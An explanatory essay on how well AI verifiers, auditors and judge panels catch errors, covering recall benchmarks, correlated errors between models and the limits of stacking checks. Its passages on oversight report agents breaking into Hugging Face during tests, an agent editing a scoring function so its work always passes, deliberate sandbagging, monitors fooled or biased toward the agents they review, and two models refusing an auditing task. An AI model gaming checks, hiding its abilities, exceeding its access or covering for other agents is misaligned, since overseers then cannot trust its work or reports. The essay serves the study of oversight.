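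The first models that reasoned at length found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months after their release, the best models found five in six. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error, and recall drops when a paper contains several. The drop matters more when the verifier is helping someone repair a paper than when it is rejecting a bad one, because repair requires finding every error, not just one. Suppose a paper has five errors and a verifier has a five-in-six chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will almost certainly find at least one, but it will find all five only 40% of the time. At 99% per error, it would find all five 95% of the time if its recall did not drop in such papers.

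Recall also needs to be considered together with false alarms, since a verifier that objected to every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching precision figure for the 99% recall. They also found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers people could leave unread. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error in the classification, and its creators expect to revise that classification.

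CRED tests successive verifiers on the same benchmark. In practice generators improve too, and if Zhou and colleagues are right, the errors that better generators still make are harder to find. The rise from 30% to 99% is therefore strong evidence that verifiers have improved, but weaker evidence that people can now rely on papers written by the newest models.

### Planted errors and native ones

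The simplest way to measure recall is to plant errors in existing work, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs for CriticGPT. Native errors, which the generator made itself, can count in a test only after somebody finds them.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than a generator's own mistakes because they often clash with the work around them. Suppose someone changes an estimate in an economics paper from 15 percentage points to 51. If the summary still gives 15, a verifier can spot the mismatch without knowing any economics. But if the generator misunderstood which regions the policy covered, every table and paragraph will rest on the same misunderstanding, and nothing will look out of place. The strong generators in Zhou and colleagues' experiment made this second kind of mistake.

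Experimenters also plant only the errors they can think of, so planted errors leave out some of the mistakes that models make on their own. A verifier from the same model family as the generator may miss mistakes that the generator overlooked. CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers was clearer on planted bugs than on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

The share of artificial cases that an AI verifier misses can depend heavily on how researchers made them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of fabricated misconduct, depending on the method used to generate it.

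Testing on native errors does not remove the problem, because a test can include only errors that somebody has already found, and these are probably easier to catch. Planted errors can also be hard, since an experimenter can make them subtler than any the generator would produce by accident. A recall figure should therefore be reported with the source of the errors, and even then it is only a rough guide to how well a verifier would catch errors from another source.

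### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long answers in which experts marked or described the errors. The subjects include medicine, maths, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. All the errors in the answers to medical exam questions occurred naturally. In other sets, experts wrote flawed solutions, or models introduced flaws on request and people reviewed them.

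Most tests of verifiers record only whether the verdict was right. With expert annotations, researchers can also check whether a verifier that rejects an answer has found the real error. If it has not, it may fail to catch errors in other answers, and its explanation will mislead anyone who relies on it.

For the medical answers, the best model identified the flaw 80% of the time, while a single clinician identified it 34% of the time. For science answers with flaws written by experts, the best model identified 69%. The subjects differ too much for this comparison to show that native errors are easier to identify, but it is some evidence that they are not always harder.

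Telling good answers from bad ones and explaining what is wrong with the bad ones were separate skills. GPT-4o sorted the science answers about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at explaining what was wrong with the flawed ones. Sorting was also difficult. The best F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted, was 0.80. A perfect verifier would score 1, and one that accepted every answer would score 0.67.

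In another test, Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution to each science problem along with the flawed one. It located the first error 79% of the time, ten percentage points more than the best model without that help. In maths the difference was smaller, 91% against 87%. Verifiers can therefore find some of the errors they would otherwise miss when they are given the right answer. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers check work by solving the problem themselves, and it suggests that they will miss more errors when nobody has the answer.

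Models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time and human programmers 26%, so part of the difficulty may be that experts disagree on what the main fault is. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether an explanation matched the expert's, which could have favoured some styles of explanation over others.

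### Checking programs written by models

A model can also write a program that does the checking. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models do this on 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. Each program had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers ran the programs on a total of 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to exploit gaps in the checks.

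Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and accepting 67% of valid ones. If half of a generator's solutions are valid, a verifier with those rates has a precision of 93% but rejects a third of the valid solutions.

These figures overstate how well the programs distinguished valid solutions from invalid ones. Many programs rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, which gives a false acceptance rate of zero. Such programs produced at least 88% of each model's false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate batch, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's programs did this. If the share was the same in the main test, the model's other programs accepted nearly all valid solutions and about 8% of invalid ones.

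Small faults could make a program reject every valid solution. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra listed the operations that a solution could use but left out a harmless lookup that the instructions allowed. The resulting program rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shopping task, a program had to recognise three office items, but its keyword list did not include headphones, and it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

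The models had tested their programs before submitting them. In the cases that Yin and colleagues examined closely, some models tested only solutions that fitted their own mistaken assumption, and others never got their program to accept a valid solution. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. A person with one solution known to be valid could discover in seconds that a program rejects everything, but people may not have such a solution for work they cannot check.

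Performance also depended on the software the model ran in. Yin and colleagues scored each model by adding its two rates and subtracting 100, so a program that always gave the same verdict would score zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 points higher in Anthropic's own coding tool, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 points lower in OpenAI's. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on the whole set-up, and anyone who changes the tools or instructions should measure them again.

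Established checking programs also had flaws. Yin and colleagues first screened the programs that came with their source benchmarks and dropped 45 of the 267 tasks because of defects. In 35 of those 45, the program counted skipped tests as passed.

### False alarms when bad work is rare

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gans and Holden, 2026, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so METR used AI agents for much of the analysis and spent about $400,000 on them.

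METR warned that these agents might have made errors that nobody caught, and that one of the models often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where a monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

METR relies on AI analysis, which prompted Hall and Thompson to measure how good such audits are (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They gave several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, agent logs that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. Two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task.

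With a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a good score. In one log, an agent had edited the scoring function so that its work would always pass. The auditors also caught around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. To create most of these sandbagging cases, someone had told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted the instruction from its reasoning.

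Whether a 5% rate of false alarms, or false rejections, is tolerable depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the work that is bad. Suppose an auditor flags 99% of bad logs and 5% of good ones, and an organisation runs it on 100,000 logs.

| Share of logs that are bad | Bad logs flagged | Good logs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,900 | 4,500 | 69% |
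| 1% | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the last row, reviewers must read 5,094 flagged logs to find 99 bad ones. At 20 minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. Even a perfect catch rate would find only one more bad log. For half of the flagged logs to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Only one of the almost 95,000 logs that the auditor passes is bad. Someone who can discard the flagged 5%, or have the generator redo it, does not need reviewers. False alarms become a burden when someone has to check every flag, as in an investigation or when good work is too valuable to discard.

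Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suited to cases where people must catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The estimate is simple to make. Let c be the share of bad logs that the auditor flags, r the share of good logs it flags, and s the share of all logs it flags. The share of bad logs is then

b = (s − r) / (c − r)

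If an auditor flags 99% of bad logs (c) and 5% of good ones (r), and it flags 5.94% of all logs, then 1% of the logs are bad. But this estimate relies on knowing r precisely. If r is really 6% on the new logs, the auditor will flag 6.93% of them, and someone who still assumes 5% will estimate that about 2% are bad, twice the true share. The same mistake matters little when bad behaviour is common. If 20% of the logs are bad, the estimate will be 21%. For rare faults, people would need to check a sample of the logs by hand to measure r.

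A program can sometimes confirm a verifier's flags in place of a person. Houngninou and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, inserted 564 bugs into four parts of a chip design. Of these, 68 changed how the design behaved but still passed its ordinary tests, even though the tests had exercised the altered parts. A language model compared the records of those tests with the written specification and looked for violations. The system confirmed 41 of the 68 by stating a formal requirement that failed on the altered design and provably held on the original. An engineer can rely on such a result without trusting the model's judgement. However, the method needs both a specification and an unaltered original, and there is no such original when the error is native rather than inserted.

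## How much does a check lose when errors overlap?

A verifier can't catch mistakes it shares with the generator. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make very reliable software by having different people write separate versions of the same program.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the programs on every input and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also wanted to use the technique for testing. They would run two versions on a huge number of cases and treat an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers by hand. Both uses relied on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently.

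In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

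Some students had independently made the same mistakes. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on every input where the second did. A shared education does not seem to explain the overlap, because the same faults appeared in programs from both universities.

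Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led team, using 20 programs and methods close to the critics' own, had since also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. They stressed that they had concluded only that failures were not independent, not that extra versions are useless.

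The extra versions helped a great deal. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini used the 1986 data to compare single programs with majority votes among three. The average program failed on 698 inputs in a million and the average trio on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on about one in a million, so overlap took away most of the improvement expected from independent failures. These figures are averages, and the same researchers point out in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

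Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and tested the 48 programs that passed an entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

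Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting is good at removing an error that only one program makes, but it keeps an error that most of them make. Trios in which two of the three programs contained the circle mistake still failed on 419 inputs.

### Why separate work goes wrong together

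Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why failures would overlap even if the programmers never communicated. They start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others, and illustrate it with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins.

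Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² in one condition and 0.6² in the other. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that both are in the condition that favors tails.

For programs, let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs,

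chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is the average squared distance of θ from its average. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice separately written programs will almost always fail together more often than independence predicts.

When failures are rare and concentrated on a few hard inputs, two programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review gives an invented example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each of the remaining inputs causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the actual rate is 0.37%, over a hundred times higher. Even so, the second program gets the right answer on more than a third of the inputs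 where the first one fails.

This argument applies to AI models as well as human programmers. Two models with no training data in common would still make overlapping errors if the same problems were hard for both, which limits the benefit of choosing a verifier from a different developer.

### Two checkers

Suppose two checkers judge the same set of false claims, and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. False agreement is the event that both accept the same false claim. It is the dangerous case, because when the checkers agree, nobody has a reason to look again. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as

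false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between the checkers' errors. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when they coincide more often than chance predicts.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, and the covariance is that rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for the rate of false agreement gives the formula.

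False agreement can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, since both checkers cannot accept a claim that the more accurate one rejects. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If they overlap as much as possible, both accept 5%. The formula fills in the values between:

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the 5% checker's errors that the other exposes | Share of the 10% checker's errors that the other exposes |
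| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% | 50% |

With these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed 0.69, because the less accurate checker makes some errors that the more accurate one does not. At that maximum, the 10% checker catches none of the 5% checker's errors, but the 5% checker catches half of the 10% checker's. A check is worthless only when the checker accepts every false claim that the other system accepts, which cannot happen if the checker has a lower error rate on the same claims.

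The last column matters most for verifiers. If the 10% model is the generator and the 5% model is the verifier, testing the verifier on all the false claims will give a false acceptance rate of 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, however, the verifier accepts 25% of the false claims that fool the generator, which are the ones that will appear in the generator's work. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, a false acceptance rate of 5% would leave about 1% of accepted answers wrong, while a rate of 25% would leave about 6% wrong. Without a verifier, 20% would be wrong.

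Gorbett and colleagues studied models that judged fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another wrote. A correlation measured on one set of claims may be wrong for another, because it depends on how much the claims vary in difficulty. For two checkers with the same error rate p, comparing the formula with Eckhardt and Lee's gives r = (variance of θ) / (p(1 − p)). If every claim were equally hard, r would be zero, but two checkers that were each wrong half the time would still both be wrong on a quarter of the claims.

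A low correlation is therefore not enough reason to choose a checker. If the 5% checker is replaced with one that wrongly accepts 15% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the 10% checker, false agreement is 2.6%. This is slightly higher than with the 5% checker at a correlation of 0.3, because the new checker's extra errors cancel the benefit of its lower correlation.

### Panels

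When there are more than two checkers, people often have them vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a panel of AI judges by its effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. The formula comes from survey statistics, which has a similar problem, since nine people from one household give a pollster less information than nine strangers would.

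Suppose there are k judges, the variance of each judge's error score is v, and the correlation between any two is r. The variance of the panel's average score is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of rv each, all divided by k²:

variance of the average = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

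Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). At r = 0.3, three judges count as 1.9 votes, nine as 2.6 and a hundred as 3.3. As the number of judges grows, the total approaches a ceiling of 1/r, or 3.33 votes in this case. At 0.39, the average correlation on one of Kohli's datasets, the ceiling is about 2.6 votes. Adding a tenth judge to such a panel gains only about 0.03 votes, so it is almost a waste of money.

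The formula measures how noisy the panel's average is, though, not how often the majority is right. Two panels with the same error rate and the same correlation can perform very differently:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier items | Half of all items, with no judges wrong | 80% of items, with 10% of judges wrong |
| Harder items | Half of all items, with 40% of judges wrong | 20% of items, with 60% of judges wrong |
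| Average judge's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling on effective votes | 4 | 4 |
| Error rate of a very large panel | Close to 0% | 20% |

On panel A, most judges are right about every item, so a large enough panel makes almost no mistakes. On panel B, most judges are wrong about the same fifth of the items, and adding judges makes a wrong majority on those items more likely. Panel B's error rate falls to about 14% with five judges, then climbs back towards the 20% of a single judge. Eckhardt and Lee proved the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of items on which more than half of voters would be wrong (exact ties count as half). For a similar reason, they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures overlap.

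Overlap can also greatly increase the number of voters needed. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 with the overlap in this example.

### Checks in series

A stricter arrangement accepts work only if it passes all of several checks. If the checks were independent, each would multiply the odds that the work is right by the same factor, a/f, and a few mediocre checks together would be nearly as good as one perfect check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026) works out what happens when the checks share weaknesses.

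The errors that survive one check are the ones the next check is most likely to miss. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers, half crude and half subtle, and a check accepts 10% of the crude ones and 50% of the subtle ones. It accepts 30 in total, 5 crude and 25 subtle. A second check with the same acceptance rates accepts about 13 of those 30, or 43%, rather than the 9 it would accept if the overall rate stayed at 30%. A third check accepts nearly half of what is left.

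Han's main example allows any mixture of crude and subtle errors. Half of the generator's answers are right, and every check accepts all the right ones. Each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. Reliability here means precision, the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Number of checks | Reliability predicted by independence | Reliability with correlated checks |
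| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two predictions agree for one check, so testing a single check would not reveal the problem. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the checks were independent. More checks still help, but slowly. Each independent check would remove 70% of the remaining errors, while in Han's example, once there are many checks, their number has to double to remove about two thirds.

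If there are some errors that the checks never catch, reliability stops improving altogether. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right and s the share of its wrong answers that every check accepts. However many checks there are, reliability cannot exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

If half of the answers are right and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, at most 91% of the answers that pass every check are right. If a share s of wrong answers always passes, the series can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/s, which is ten in this case. The series may get close to that limit after a few checks, and further checks would then add almost nothing.

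This ceiling is also hard to measure. Enough checks will catch an error that each check accepts 97% of the time, but that error still passes five checks in a row 86% of the time, so it looks much like one that always passes. In Han's simulations, five verdicts on each wrong answer were barely enough to distinguish the two cases, while 50 were sufficient. Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, provided someone knows which answers are wrong.

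### When more checks do harm

So far the checks in Han's example have accepted every right answer. Real verifiers reject some right answers, and adding enough checks can then make the accepted work less reliable. In Han's second example, each check accepts 67% of right answers on average and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks' errors were independent, reliability would approach 100% as checks were added. Instead it rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty.

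An extra check improves reliability only if, among the answers that have passed every earlier check, it accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. The first check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. But with each check, the remaining wrong answers are increasingly those that nearly always pass, while few of the right answers in this example pass that consistently. The fifth check accepts 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. The sixth accepts 76% and 78%, so it rejects a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

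Whether this eventually happens depends on whether more wrong answers or more right answers almost always pass. A verifier's average error rates are not enough to determine this. Correct but unusual work is especially at risk, because a verifier may reject it every time. Repeated checks also reject a large share of right answers well before reliability peaks. In Han's second example, only 18% of the right answers remain after five checks, and about 1% after twenty.

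Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also treats the checks as interchangeable, like repeated runs of one verifier or several members of one model family, so it doesn't cover checks with different weaknesses. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs with different weaknesses. They showed that using different methods to develop the programs lowers the chance that they fail together. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the programs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

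In the earlier example of 100 wrong answers, one check left 5 crude and 25 subtle errors, and a second check of the same kind left 13 in total. Suppose the second check instead accepts 50% of the crude errors and 10% of the subtle ones. It is no better than the first check on average, but it would leave only 5 errors, fewer than the 9 expected if the two checks erred independently. Even a worse check, which accepts 40% of both kinds, would leave 12. That is one fewer than a second copy of the original check leaves, although the worse check would miss a third more errors than the original on a fresh set.

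## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Since 2025, several groups have measured how often a generator and its verifier get the same items wrong, a rate that cannot be derived from first principles. They have mostly used questions with known answers, where errors are easy to count.

### Two models, one wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It used models' answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

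A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the chance rate to 13%, but the average pair still chose the same wrong option 42% of the time.

These figures show that models share errors more often than random guessing would produce, but not that they share more errors than people do. Multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, and two people answering independently might often choose the same one.

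The figures also suggest that a verifier might still catch some errors on problems it cannot solve. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to compare the generator's answer with their own. A verifier that does this will reject a wrong answer if it differs from its own wrong answer. At the average rates, it would catch 40% of such errors on Helm and 58% on the Hugging Face questions.

Having the same developer raised the matching rate by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another 8. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than developer. Two models from different companies match on an estimated 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points.

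Models with different brand names may still be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

The researchers also used one model as a judge, marking the other models against its answers. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. It underrated stronger models because it marked them wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it had missed.

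### Better models make more similar errors

Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so raw agreement can't show whether errors are becoming more alike as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 65.3% of the questions. If they instead agree on 80%, that is 42% of the way from 65.3% to complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.42. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as more alike than two that confidently disagree.

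Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not clearly remove it.

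Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, but both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent evidence. Both studies also predate the models of 2026. If the trend has continued, mistakes now overlap more among the strong models that people would most like to use to check one another.

AI judges have also given higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine showed this pattern even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and higher marks is a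 correlation, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability.

A small model can sometimes get right what a larger one gets wrong. In a separate experiment on 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues trained small models and larger ones on the right answers. The larger models had several times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but still got about 14% of test items wrong. The averages imply that the small models got about a fifth of those items right, which is encouraging for the use of a weaker trusted model as the verifier.

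### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested a panel of nine AI judges that should have been diverse, since they came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two sets of questions, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The reference answer for these three sets was the majority view of 100 people. In a fourth set, RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot answers, and the reference answers were fixed.

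| Questions | Effective number of votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would, and their majority vote never clearly beat the best judge. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. But someone without the right answers wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect against picking a bad one.

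Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. That is an error rate of 9%, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Sending only disagreements to a human reviewer would have missed all 29 errors.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people would do better, with ten annotators giving as much information as four to six independent ones. But this comparison favours people. An "error" on these questions means disagreeing with the human majority, so a mistake that most people share counts as the right answer. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing labels from the pooled answers, rather than tracking each person's answers across questions.

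Ambiguous questions do not seem to fully explain why the judges make the same mistakes. The overlap remained on RewardBench and on items where at least 80% of people agreed, for which the panel had 2.7 effective votes. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%.

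Choosing judges from different companies also did little to reduce the correlation between them. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

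### Why combining weak verifiers can still work

Combining verifiers has nevertheless brought large gains elsewhere. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some were ordinary language models acting as judges, and the rest were reward models, which developers train to score answers. For each question in four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers and Weaver picked one.

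The first answer was right 68.4% of the time, averaged over the four sets. Taking the most common of the 100 answers, without any verifier, raised this to 72.2%. Weaver raised it to 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of the questions, so Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with a perfect verifier.

Weaver did this by giving better verifiers more weight and discarding those that seemed too poor to help. Judging verifiers' quality normally requires many questions with known answers. Weaver estimates their quality mostly from how often they agree with one another, and uses known answers for only 1% of the questions, to estimate roughly how many of the generator's answers are right. The method assumes that the verifiers' verdicts are independent of one another among right answers, and also among wrong ones.

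Kohli tested a similar method on the nine judges, and it made the panel slightly worse on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%). Even setting the judges' weights from the known answers barely helped. Across all four sets, the best stable method closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

The two results are compatible because the verifiers and their tasks differed. Kohli's judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so giving the better ones more weight could help little. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting them equally let the poor ones outweigh the good ones, and much of Weaver's gain came from correcting that. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 69.1%, barely better than taking the first answer.

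Weaver's task also tolerated more errors, because Weaver had to find only one right answer among 100, while Kohli's panel had to judge every item correctly. If 40 of the 100 answers are right, an error shared by every verifier does no harm unless it makes a wrong answer score higher than all 40. This doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular piece of work is right. Weaver also returns an answer when all 100 are wrong, which accounts for about two-thirds of its mistakes.

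The studies agree where they can be compared directly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined up to 15 verifiers, adding them in order of accuracy. The combination outperformed the best single verifier by up to 8.5 points, but each added verifier helped less. They attribute the shrinking gains to biases that the verifiers share on hard examples. Weighting the verifiers can correct for a bad one, but not for a mistake that all the good ones make.

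### When a model checks its own answers

A generator and verifier should share the most mistakes when they are the same model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from other families. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. They measured what they call verifier gain, the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points.

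Self-checking brought the smallest gains. Models that solved more problems gained no more from it than weaker models did, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Training models to reason at length made them much better at solving problems but worse at catching their own errors.

One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The reasoning models' wrong answers have already passed those checks, so another check is unlikely to catch many of them.

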